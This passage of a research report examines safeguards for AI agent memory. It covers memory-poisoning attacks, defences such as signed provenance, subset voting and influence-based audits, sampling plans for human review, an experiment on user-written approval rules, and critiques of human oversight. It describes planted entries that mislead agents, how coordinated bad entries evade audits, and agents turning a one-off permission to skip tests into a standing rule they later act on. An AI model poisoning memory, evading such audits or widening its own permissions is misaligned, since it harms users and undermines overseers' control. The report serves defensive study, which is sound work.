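The proof also needs the filter to admit at least some false but relevant text, a condition the theorem doesn't state. A filter that blocked everything would be perfectly safe, though useless. The theorem also doesn't apply to checks that use more than the entry's text. Looking up the limit in the company's expense system would be one such check, and Copilot's check of a memory against the code it cites is another.

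The theorem also covers only the worst case, so a filter with no guarantee may still stop most attacks in practice, as the consistency check did in MemPoison. The theorem does not directly cover human reviewers, although a reviewer who sees only the text of an entry has the same problem as the filter.

Sharma's remedy starts with a provenance check. The system uses a secret key to sign each entry that arrives through the approved route, and at retrieval it ignores any entry without a valid signature. In tests, this stopped every attack that inserted entries directly into the database. It did not stop false entries saved through the agent's normal process, which still misled the agent in 93 to 100% of cases. The staging note would also have a valid signature, because a signature shows only how an entry arrived, not whether it is true.

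A second safeguard limits the influence of any one entry. The system retrieves 20 signed entries, picks five at random and has the model answer the question from those five. It does this five times, and another model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system then returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 entries is bad, each pick has a one-in-four chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five picks include it is

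10 × (¼)³ × (¾)² + 5 × (¼)⁴ × ¾ + (¼)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

In 450 trials with one bad entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The guarantee weakens as bad entries accumulate, with the limit rising to 40% for two bad entries among the 20 and 68% for three. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

The same arithmetic applies to good entries. If only one of the 20 retrieved entries mentions a user's allergy, there is only about a 10% chance that most of the picks will include it. The method therefore works better for facts supported by several entries than for facts that appear only once. It also depends on the model that labels the answers. Each of Sharma's test scenarios had a known correct answer, but in ordinary use the model may not know which answer is right.

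### Tracing harm back to an entry

Once something has gone wrong, investigators have evidence that nobody had before, namely the outcome. *MemAudit* is a method that uses this evidence to find the entries responsible. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, rerun the task without one of the retrieved entries and see whether the harm disappears. The influence of entry m is

I(m) = h(with m) − h(without m)

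Here h is 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an untested checkout release has charged customers twice. An investigator could repeat the release on a copy of the shop, leaving out one memory entry each time. If the agent skips the tests when the staging note is present but runs them when it is missing, the note scores 1.

MemAudit also scores each entry for contradicting similar entries in the store. It combines this score with the influence score, which gets 60% of the weight, and deletes the entries that rank highest.

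Tan and colleagues tested this on three models with planted entries. On a question-answering task, the attacks succeeded 50 to 70% of the time before the audit. Afterwards, the success rate was 0% for two models and 10% for the third. On a simulated shopping task, the success rate fell from at least 80% to 0% for all three. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference.

The method weakens sharply when bad entries are common. It worked well when they made up 15 to 20% of the store, but at about 25%, attacks still succeeded 40 to 87% of the time after the audit. Suppose three notes all say that agents may skip slow staging tests. Removing any one of them doesn't change what the agent does, because it still follows the other two, so all three get an influence score of 0. Bad entries that agree with each other also no longer look like contradictions.

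The results also depend on how MemAudit weights its two scores. When influence had 40% or 80% of the weight instead of 60%, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. Someone auditing a different system wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

An audit also can't start until someone notices harm. Investigators then need to find out which entries the agent retrieved and to rerun what it did. If every untested release happened to go well, nobody would have a reason to investigate the staging note.

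Zou and colleagues tested MemAudit on their plausible-looking entries. They measured harm as the extra share of a task's requirements that the agent failed because of a bad entry. The harm averaged 48 percentage points with no defence, 44 with a filter for suspicious inputs and 26 with MemAudit. Adding provenance checks and a confirmation step to the audit reduced it to 21 points, which is still more than two-fifths of the harm with no defence.

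Finding and deleting the responsible entry can still leave its content in memory, because that content may have spread to newer entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted information through 155 long sequences of tasks, using five memory systems, and tracked separately whether the original entry stayed in memory and whether its content spread to new ones.

The paper on *memorywire* tests seven ways to clean up a memory store containing 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, but this is possible only if the system recorded each entry's source when it was written. When harmful instructions were inside otherwise good entries from trusted sources, no automatic method removed them without also destroying the good information. The software's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

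*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair than simply deleting a bad entry. The repair traces which of the agent's later conclusions relied on the entry, keeps those with independent support and reruns the affected work. Neither method can reverse an action outside the system.

### What checks cost when nothing is wrong

Most memory entries are harmless, so a check mostly examines entries that don't need it. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the downsides of four automatic defences when nobody was attacking the agent. The test used five long conversations, with 750 messages and 255 questions in each run, and repeated every condition three times.

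| Defence | When it acts | Share it blocked | Extra tokens (units of text the model processes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | At writing | 0% of messages | 0% |
| Check of each message's source | At writing | 0% of messages | 0% |
| Language model looks for suspicious messages | At writing | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Language model judges retrieved memories | At retrieval | 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% |

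Using all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence, although the study could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The result for the source check means little, because the check had nothing to block when the test treated every message as coming from the user.

The defence at retrieval did more damage than the accuracy figures show. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two contained anything that justified dropping them, and 26 were relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the agent answered wrongly with the defence and correctly without it.

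The two language-model checks also received different information. The check at writing received the whole message and the speaker's name, while the check at retrieval received only a short extracted memory, without the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests giving the retrieval check both, but hasn't tested whether this would help. That check could also repeat its mistakes, and it dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times on average.

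By comparison, the people in Zou's study rejected about 11% of sound entries. Human review may therefore lose more useful notes than an automatic check, as well as taking more time. But the two studies used very different material, and Bhowmik didn't test how many attacks the automatic checks would stop.

These losses were all measured on questions about past conversations. Withholding a memory could matter more for an agent that takes actions, for example if the memory was "always back up the database first".

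### Comparing the three stages

| | At writing | At retrieval | In a later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | The session that produced the entry, and a user who may still remember it | The current task and the other entries the agent retrieved | The outcome and any surviving logs |
| Delay | None, or until the next digest | Until an agent first needs the entry, perhaps weeks | Until someone notices harm or decides to look |
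| Main cost | A person's time or a model call for each write | A check each time an agent retrieves an entry | An investigation and repeated reruns |
| What is still reversible | Everything, because the entry has had no effect | The planned action, but not the effects of earlier uses | Most of the agent's memory, but not every outside effect |
| Number of items | Every proposed write | Every retrieved entry, often the same ones repeatedly | The entries involved in one incident, or the whole store |

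Checking at retrieval doesn't necessarily mean checking less. Bhowmik's defences at writing judged 750 messages per run, while the one at retrieval judged 2,550 memories, because the agent retrieved ten for each question. In general, if agents make W writes and start S sessions that each retrieve k entries, checking at retrieval involves fewer items only when

S × k < W

For the developer whose ten agents make 400 writes in 80 sessions a day, this would require fewer than five entries per session. Software can check more, but a person would do better to check only the entries behind a risky action.

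The memory system also affects what a check at retrieval can do. Hermes loads its memory before the user sets a task, so a check that compares entries with the task would have to wait until the agent is about to act.

### How each stage helps the others

Checks at retrieval and in a later audit depend on records made at writing, because without them a check can use only the entry's text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each entry carry its source, date, author and supporting evidence, along with any later changes. The entry should also show whether it is a direct observation or the agent's inference.

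*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that uses this information before the agent acts. The system records which entries the agent derived from which others, and it refuses a sensitive action if the entry that justifies it can be traced back too directly to an untrusted outside source. This can stop a planted instruction even after the agent has reworded it several times. It would not stop the staging note, which came from a trusted user.

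The result of a check at writing can also be useful later. *MemGuard* has a language model judge whether the experience behind an entry was successful, well supported and likely to apply elsewhere. It stores the verdict with the entry and uses it again when the agent retrieves, merges or archives entries. Wang and colleagues compared this with using the same kind of verdict only to decide what to store. Keeping the verdict led to more successful work in all 16 combinations of model and test.

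For the staging note, the record might read "Developer's instruction, 3 March, during a typo correction; wider rule inferred by the agent". A reviewer could see before approving the note that the rule goes further than the instruction. If the reviewer approved it anyway, software could compare the typo correction with the checkout change three weeks later and ask the colleague whether to run the tests. If that check also failed, an investigator could use the record to find other notes the agent derived from the same exception.

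Audit findings can also improve the earlier checks. After the double charges, the team could add a written rule that checkout releases always need staging tests. The next time an agent proposed a note about skipping them, a reviewer or a program could detect at writing that it contradicted the rule, without knowing the situation in which the note would be used.

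## Random sampling, risk-based selection and fixed rules

A reviewer who has time to read only some of an agent's memory writes needs a way to choose which ones. Software can select writes at random, select those with the highest estimated risk (triage), or apply a fixed rule such as "ask me about every permission". Hardly anyone has compared these methods on memory entries, so most of the evidence in this section comes from factory inspection, animal disease surveys and one experiment on agent actions.

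### Forty reviews on a day of 400 writes

Suppose the developer's ten agents make 400 writes a day, two of those writes are harmful (a base rate of 0.5%), and the developer has time to review 40.

If software picks the 40 at random, the chance that they include at least one harmful write is

1 − (360/400) × (359/399) ≈ 19%

Here 360/400 is the chance that the sample leaves out one of the harmful writes, and 359/399 is the chance that it then leaves out the other. On average the developer sees one harmful write every five days.

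Suppose instead that triage flags 40 writes, including 80% of the harmful ones. The developer then sees an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 harmful writes a day, eight times as many as in a random sample of 40. The 80% is an assumption, and the test by Qi and colleagues is a poor guide to it because almost half of the entries in that test were unfit, compared with two in 400 here.

The developer may not recognise a harmful write when reviewing it, so each figure has to be multiplied by the catch rate. The table uses catch rates of 60%, roughly the rate at which people in Yan's experiment blocked overreaching actions, and 20%, roughly the rate at which people in Zou's study rejected plausible but harmful memory entries.

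| What the developer reviews | Harmful writes shown per day | Caught at a 60% catch rate | Caught at a 20% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random writes | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 40 writes flagged by triage | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| All 400 writes | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Triage does better than random sampling whenever the flagged 40 include more than 10% of the harmful writes. Even a crude risk score could reach that share when the harmful writes are honest mistakes. It might fall short against an attacker who knows how the score works and words each entry to look harmless. A random sample gives every write the same one-in-ten chance of review, regardless of its wording.

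The same numbers help to decide how much review is worth the time. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe a way to budget for cattle disease surveys, which adds the cost of testing to the expected cost of the infections that testing misses. For memory, reading a write for 8 seconds at a 60% catch rate saves time overall if a harmful one would waste more than:

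- about 6 minutes, for a write that triage has flagged
- about 44 minutes, for a write picked at random from all 400
- about 3 hours 20 minutes, for a write that triage has passed over

An untested checkout release could easily cost more than any of these. A wrong note about commit messages probably wouldn't cost even six minutes.

### What only a random sample can show

Triage gives the developer no information about the writes it passes over. If the developer finds one harmful write a day among the flagged 40, the 360 unflagged writes might contain none or 20.

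Suppose an agent often turns one-off permissions into standing rules, in words that the risk score treats as harmless, so that 18 of the 360 unflagged writes are harmful. If the developer gave ten of the 40 daily reviews to a random sample of unflagged writes, the sample would include a harmful one every two days on average. The team would soon learn that the score was missing many harmful writes. In Qi's test, the automatic check would have stored 11 entries that people rejected, and a small sample would have exposed that problem too.

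Ten random reviews a day are too few to reveal a small gap in triage, though. If triage missed 0.4 harmful writes a day, the random sample would include one of them about every 90 working days.

Software can also combine random sampling with risk-based selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how an online platform can estimate how much of what its users see breaks the rules. A risk score affects each item's chance of selection but doesn't decide whether the item breaks the rules. For memory, software might select high-scoring writes for review with a chance of one in two and low-scoring writes with a chance of one in 20. In the estimate of the base rate, each harmful write found would then count as two if it came from the high-scoring group and as 20 if it came from the low-scoring group. The developer would see more harmful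 writes than with a plain random sample, but a single harmful write found in the low-scoring group would change the estimate a lot.

An estimate of the base rate will also be wrong if the team counts every rejected write as harmful. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of harmful writes and 6% of sound ones. In a random sample of 400 writes, two of them harmful, the reviewer would reject about 25, about 24 of them sound. The team would estimate a base rate of about 6%, when the true rate is 0.5%. Meletis and colleagues note that disease surveys can usually ignore false alarms, because investigators follow up every positive test. A memory team would likewise need to check each rejected write against the session it came from.

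### When a sample contains nothing harmful

A clean sample doesn't mean that the base rate is zero. If p is the base rate, the chance that n random writes are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

When a random sample of n items contains no cases of an event, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's rate at about 3/n. The rule works well for samples of more than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication and might think they never would. If 300 randomly sampled memory writes include no harmful entry, the base rate of harmful entries is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

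At 400 writes a day, that 1% limit could still mean four harmful writes a day, twice as many as in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reviewing 3,000 writes and finding none harmful, which would take 75 days at 40 a day.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful entry. With a catch rate of c, the limit becomes 3/(n × c).

| Catch rate | Highest base rate still plausible after 300 writes with nothing found | Harmful writes per day at that rate |
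|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 4 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 7 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 20 |

Vets face the same problem with scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* considers a country that tests 4,092 sheep when about 0.65 in every thousand have the atypical form. The chance of finding no cases is 7% if testing detects every infected animal and 26% if it detects half. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers in a drug trial looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none.

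A developer therefore needs to estimate c, and can do so by planting test entries. A small number of entries gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer rejects 12 of 20 planted entries, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the limit after 300 clean writes between 1.2% and 2.8%.

How the software draws the sample matters too. Writes from one session tend to resemble each other, because one misunderstanding can produce several bad notes. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a correction for animals from the same herd, which divides the sample size by

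D = 1 + (s − 1)ρ

For memory, s would be the number of writes reviewed from each session, and ρ would measure how alike those writes are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.2, five writes from each of 60 sessions would give about as much information as 167 independent writes, and the limit would rise from 1% to 1.8%. Reviewing one write from each of many sessions avoids most of this loss, but the reviewer then has to understand more sessions.

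Finding one harmful entry doesn't prove that the base rate is above 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about disease surveys designed around a threshold. A single positive doesn't show that the disease is more common than the threshold, although an all-negative sample supports the conclusion that it is rarer.

### What factory inspectors learned

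Manufacturers faced this choice long before software developers did. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Firing every bullet as a test would have left none to ship, but skipping the tests would have risked failures in battle. Inspectors tested a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch based on the results.

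Using acceptance sampling for memory writes would be a mistake. If the developer accepted a day's 400 writes whenever a random 40 were all sound, a day with two harmful writes would pass 81% of the time, even with a perfect reviewer. A day with eight would pass 43% of the time. Rejecting the whole day because of one harmful write would discard hundreds of sound ones. The developer most needs an estimate of the writes' quality, but NIST points out that acceptance sampling is meant for deciding about a batch, not for estimating its quality.

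A later plan suits memory better because it deals with items one at a time. The engineer Harold Dodge devised it for production lines, and *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains the steps. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction, and returns to full checking after finding a defective item. A developer could review every write a new agent proposed until 50 in a row were sound, then review one in ten.

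The weakness of this plan is that a careless reviewer earns the lighter workload sooner. If 2% of writes are harmful, a reviewer who catches all of them has a 36% chance of finding none in the first 50 writes. The chance is 55% for a reviewer who catches 60% of them and 82% for one who catches 20%. A team using this plan would need to plant test entries from the start.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011) covers "data or records" as well as manufactured goods, but memory review doesn't always meet its conditions. Inspection must be quick, the process must be capable of stable quality, and enough staff must be nearby to return to full inspection at short notice. An agent's error rate could change suddenly if it received a new model or began reading web pages, so full review should restart after such a change. The developer with 400 writes a day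 couldn't do that review alone and would have to run fewer agents or leave writes staged.

Two other parts of the standard would also work well for reviewing agent memory. Inspectors can sample items that colleagues have already checked, to find out how much those colleagues miss. Whoever is responsible for the product can also require that every item be inspected for critical defects, meaning those likely to make the product dangerous, even when sampling is enough for scratches. In a 1942 passage that NIST quotes, Dodge said that inspection should increase with the importance of what it checks and decrease as quality improves. An agent's good record on notes about formatting could justify less review of those notes, but not of notes about permissions.

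### Yan's experiment with user-written rules

With fixed rules, people can inspect every critical item and skip the rest. But in an experiment from August 2026, Yan found that people who wrote their own rules had weaker protection than people who approved everything. The experiment covered agent actions, not memory writes.

All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach. Of the participants, 34 were asked about every action and 44 were asked only about actions a model had selected. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

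People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than that group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people whose approval requests were selected by a model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to 199 requests about overreaching actions, of which participants approved 133. Another 15 overreaching actions went ahead under "allow" rules, so a person had explicitly approved nearly nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

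| Overreaching action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
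| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because the people most opposed to an action could have chosen "never", which would leave them out of the right-hand column. But that can't explain the whole difference, because when the automatic outcomes are included, 60% of the overreach went ahead for people with rules, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action.

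Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Ten participants chose "never", and another 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the task but then chose "ask" as the rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

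People with rules answered fewer requests, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent writing the rules was included. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

### Rules that ask and rules that decide

Yan's result is a problem for any memory gate whose only rule is "ask me about permissions". Such a rule sends the staging note to the developer, who may still approve it. If people approved overbroad notes as often as Yan's participants approved overreach under "ask", two-thirds of those the rule flagged would enter memory.

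A rule that decides what gets stored doesn't depend on someone paying attention later. The rule "Never store a permission to skip a check because of a single request" would have blocked the staging note without anyone reading it. But it would also block an exception that the developer wanted to keep, and the developer would have to add that exception to the project's written instructions instead.

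The experiment covered only one short scripted day, with no real money or data at stake. Three of the four categories contained both required and overreaching actions, so "ask" was a reasonable answer for people who couldn't see what was coming. Narrower categories might have led to firmer rules. After random assignment had ended, Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone. The difference was similar before they joined, at 25 points, but only 16 people had written rules by then. The three designs differed in more than who wrote the rules, and Yan did not ask people why they approved what they did, so the result doesn't show that writing a rule makes someone careless. It also doesn't cover rules that a company or a security team writes for everyone.

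Even a firm rule works only if software correctly identifies what falls under it. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The system let through 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the share wrongly let through to 11%. The model had made the remaining errors with confidence.

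Yan suggests that after several similar approvals, software could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the user's decision. Using answers from 205 people about sharing data with an assistant, the system matched a person's own choice 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions. But people in that study often shared too much or too little, and a system that copies their decisions also reproduces those mistakes.

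Users also need a way to undo learned rules. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, two turn a user's past decisions into policy without giving the user a way to prevent or reverse the change. A memory system that did the same would repeat the error in the staging note.

### Signals of a risky memory write

A fixed rule or a risk score needs something to go on. Six features of a write seem most useful.

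| Signal | Example | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or goal content | "Staging tests may be skipped when they are slow" | It can remove a check or change what the agent tries to achieve |
| Untrusted source | A package recommendation from a web page | An outsider may have planted it |
| Wide scope | "Before any release", with no project or condition | It covers cases that nobody considered |
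| Shared use | A fact that every agent on the project loads | A mistake affects people who never saw the entry |
| Long life | An exception with no end date | It outlasts the situation that justified it |
| Change to an existing rule | "Before major releases" replaces "before every release" | It can weaken something a person chose deliberately |

Software can check in the memory store whether an entry is shared, when it expires and whether it replaces another. These properties take little compute to check and are hard to fake. Judging whether a sentence grants permission or is too broad requires a language model, which can get this wrong.

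The source of a memory is easy to check only if the agent has kept track of it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summaries can drop the warning attached to untrusted material. For example, a web page's advice to use a package might become "the team uses this package", which reads like a fact from a colleague. The paper proposes keeping the source in records that the platform controls and checking them again before the agent takes a high-risk action.

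It makes more sense to judge an entry by what it could lead to than to reject it just because its source is untrusted. Agents learn many true things from web pages, and Lin and colleagues report that strong penalties for untrusted sources can improve accuracy but can also exclude legitimate evidence. *MemLineage* treats money transfers, file changes, outgoing web requests and running code as sensitive actions. A note from a web page that could lead to one of these needs more care than a note about an image format.

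How suspicious an entry looks is also a poor measure of its risk. *DriftGuard* (2026) instructs its scoring model to judge whether a memory would change the outcome of the current task, and warns that a harmless-looking memory can deserve a high score. That method requires a known task, but when an agent proposes a note, nobody knows which later tasks it will affect. Selection therefore has to rely on the six signals instead.

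An entry that grants a permission should be reviewed for that reason alone, while wide scope, shared use and long life should matter mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Just counting the signals would work badly, because harmless entries can have nearly as many as risky ones. The staging note has all four, since it grants a permission, covers every release, applies to the whole team and never expires. "Product photos must be smaller than 500 KB" has three and is harmless. This weighting is a judgment that nobody has tested on real memory writes, and reviewers disagree about which entries are risky.

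A team that tightens its rules should also check whether the agent's memory becomes less useful. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) argues for measuring usefulness and the risk of planted entries together, because one change to a memory system can raise both while another can reduce risk with little loss of usefulness. The team could estimate how many good notes the rules had kept out by reading a random sample of refused writes.

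### Which writes to review

The developer with 40 reviews a day could combine all three methods. Fixed rules might select 15 writes for separate decisions, digests might use another 15 reviews, and the last ten could go to a random sample of everything else. But the number of writes that match a fixed rule will vary. If 60 match on one day, any the developer can't review should stay staged, because approving them in bulk would defeat the purpose of the rule.

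In the table below, "gate" means a person decides on each entry separately before it takes effect. "Batch" means the entry waits for a digest. "Sample" means the entry takes effect immediately and a person reads a random share of such entries. "Save freely" means no person normally reads the entry. No study has tested this arrangement as a whole.

| Memory write | Treatment | Evidence or inference |
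|---|---|---|
| Permission to skip a check, spend money, delete data or share private information | Refuse by rule if it rests on a single request; otherwise gate, with the user's own words | Evidence: Liang and colleagues found that agents broadened most such notes and later acted on them. Yan's results suggest that asking alone is weak protection. |
| Change to the agent's goals, or to a rule a person has set | Gate, with the old text beside the new | Inference: a small change in wording can remove a safeguard. No one has measured how well people notice this. |
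| Entry from an untrusted source that could lead to a sensitive action | Hold by rule, check against an independent source, then gate | Evidence: people in Zou's study rejected only about a fifth of plausible harmful entries, so a person's approval is not enough. |
| Sensitive personal fact, such as an allergy | Gate, unless the user has already agreed to that category | Inference from the argument about consent. The fact may be true and still unwelcome. |
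| Shared project fact that the agent can check against code | Sample, with an automatic check at retrieval | Evidence: GitHub's agents found the contradiction in every test case, but GitHub tested only obvious ones. |
| Working habit or project decision that the agent has inferred | Batch, next to related entries | Inference: the user can judge these well, and a short delay usually costs little. |
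| Preference about formatting or tone | Sample | Inference: a mistake is cheap and easy to notice. The sample shows whether riskier notes are ending up in this group. |
| Routine detail that expires within a day, such as where a build log is | Save freely | Inference: a short life limits the damage, provided that software enforces the expiry. |

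## When approval is real oversight and when it only shifts blame

An approval prompt gives a person the chance to stop a bad entry, and it records their approval if they let it through. If they had no realistic chance of spotting the problem, the prompt may do little except assign blame. The main critiques of human oversight concern government algorithms, power plants, aircraft and cars, but many of the same problems could arise with memory writes.

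### A name on every entry

Suppose the untested checkout release charges customers twice, and the team looks for the cause. The memory log shows the entry "staging tests may be skipped when they are slow", followed by the developer's name and the word "approved". The developer is partly responsible. But the agent wrote the entry, the software maker chose to show it without mentioning the typo, and a manager may have decided that one person could supervise ten agents.

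Even careful reviewers will approve some harmful entries. If two of 400 daily writes are harmful, a reviewer who catches 60% of them will approve an average of 0.8 a day, or about 200 in a year of 250 working days. At the same rates, a developer with one assistant and 20 writes a day would approve about ten a year. Whenever one of these entries does damage, the log will show who approved it.

Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The documents cover tools such as software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

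Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and move responsibility from the leaders who adopt the algorithms to the staff who use them.

On the first flaw, Green cites a study in which London police considered a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US did override an algorithm's recommendations, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. So frequent refusals don't prove that oversight is good either.

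Green's clearest example of the second flaw comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

However, Green mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. Green is pessimistic partly because governments often adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, so the person overseeing the algorithm has to check something more accurate than they are. This problem applies only to some memory entries. Users know more than the agent about their own preferences, but may know less about a software package that the agent read about online.

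### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

Elish discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A reviewer who sees only the text of the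 staging note has a similar problem, because the missing information makes the wrong decision look reasonable.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot stopped working. One of the pilots raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the angle reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them on other planes.

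Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A company could likewise consider its memory gate successful whenever it shows a prompt. Any harmful entry that got through would then count as the reviewer's mistake.

In 2015, Tesla proposed a feature that is even closer to an approval prompt. The driver would have had to approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click would have shown who had agreed to the manoeuvre, but not whether the driver had looked at the road.

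Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. Also, by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already shown that the manufacturer was at fault.

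Harm from memory entries can also emerge slowly, which may leave time for a fair investigation. But unlike the technicians, who could say they never saw the overdoses, the reviewer can't claim never to have seen the entry.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Requiring human approval for memory writes could likewise reduce harm while being unfair to the reviewers.

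### Four benefits, tested separately

Defenders of approval can reply that an imperfect check is still worth having because it might discourage bad proposals, give users a say, leave a record, and catch errors that only the user would recognise. These benefits depend on different things, so an approval check can provide one without the others.

Approval discourages bad proposals only if reviewers catch a decent share of them. If a developer trains an agent on users' decisions and reviewers catch only 20% of harmful entries, the other 80% are approved and training rewards the agent for them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries. Outsiders who plant entries have even less reason to stop, because they lose little when an attempt is rejected. Approval may put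 more pressure on the agent's developer, since users who see poor proposals can complain.

A user can give real consent without being able to spot planted entries. For example, someone who is asked about a note on their gluten allergy can make a real choice about it. But consent doesn't make an entry safe, since the developer also consented to the staging note. Someone who clicks "approve all" without reading the list hasn't made a real choice about any of the entries.

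Users' feeling of control is weak evidence that a memory gate protects them, so a company can't show that its gate works by reporting that users feel in control. In Yan's experiment, the least protected group's ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups.

A record of memory entries is useful however many bad ones reviewers catch, but software can log each entry's source, date and wording without human approval. Approval adds the reviewer's name and decision. To be fair to the reviewer, the log should also include what the screen displayed, how long it was open and how many other entries the person had reviewed that day. Without those details, the record is mainly useful for finding someone to blame. With them, it might show that the reviewer had five seconds to decide and never saw the original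 message.

The last benefit is the strongest argument for approval, but it justifies asking users only about entries that depend on their own knowledge. It also depends on users noticing the errors, and nobody has measured whether they do in their own memory entries.

Green adds that even perfect oversight can't justify a system that shouldn't exist. Suppose an AI office assistant keeps notes on employees' health. A manager could check every note for accuracy, but the employees might still object to the assistant keeping such notes at all.

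### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in an August 2026 paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who hand their work to agents practise it less, know less about what is going on, and become worse at noticing mistakes. Unlike fatigue, which can pass after a break, this loss builds up over months.

The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in. If agents handle every release for six months, the developer may forget which staging tests protect the checkout, and would then struggle to judge a note about skipping them, even when well rested.

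This argument draws on studies of automation, research on people who write essays with language models, and developers' own accounts of supervising agents, rather than on a new experiment. None of this evidence shows whether someone who reviews memory entries would lose the necessary skills, or how quickly.

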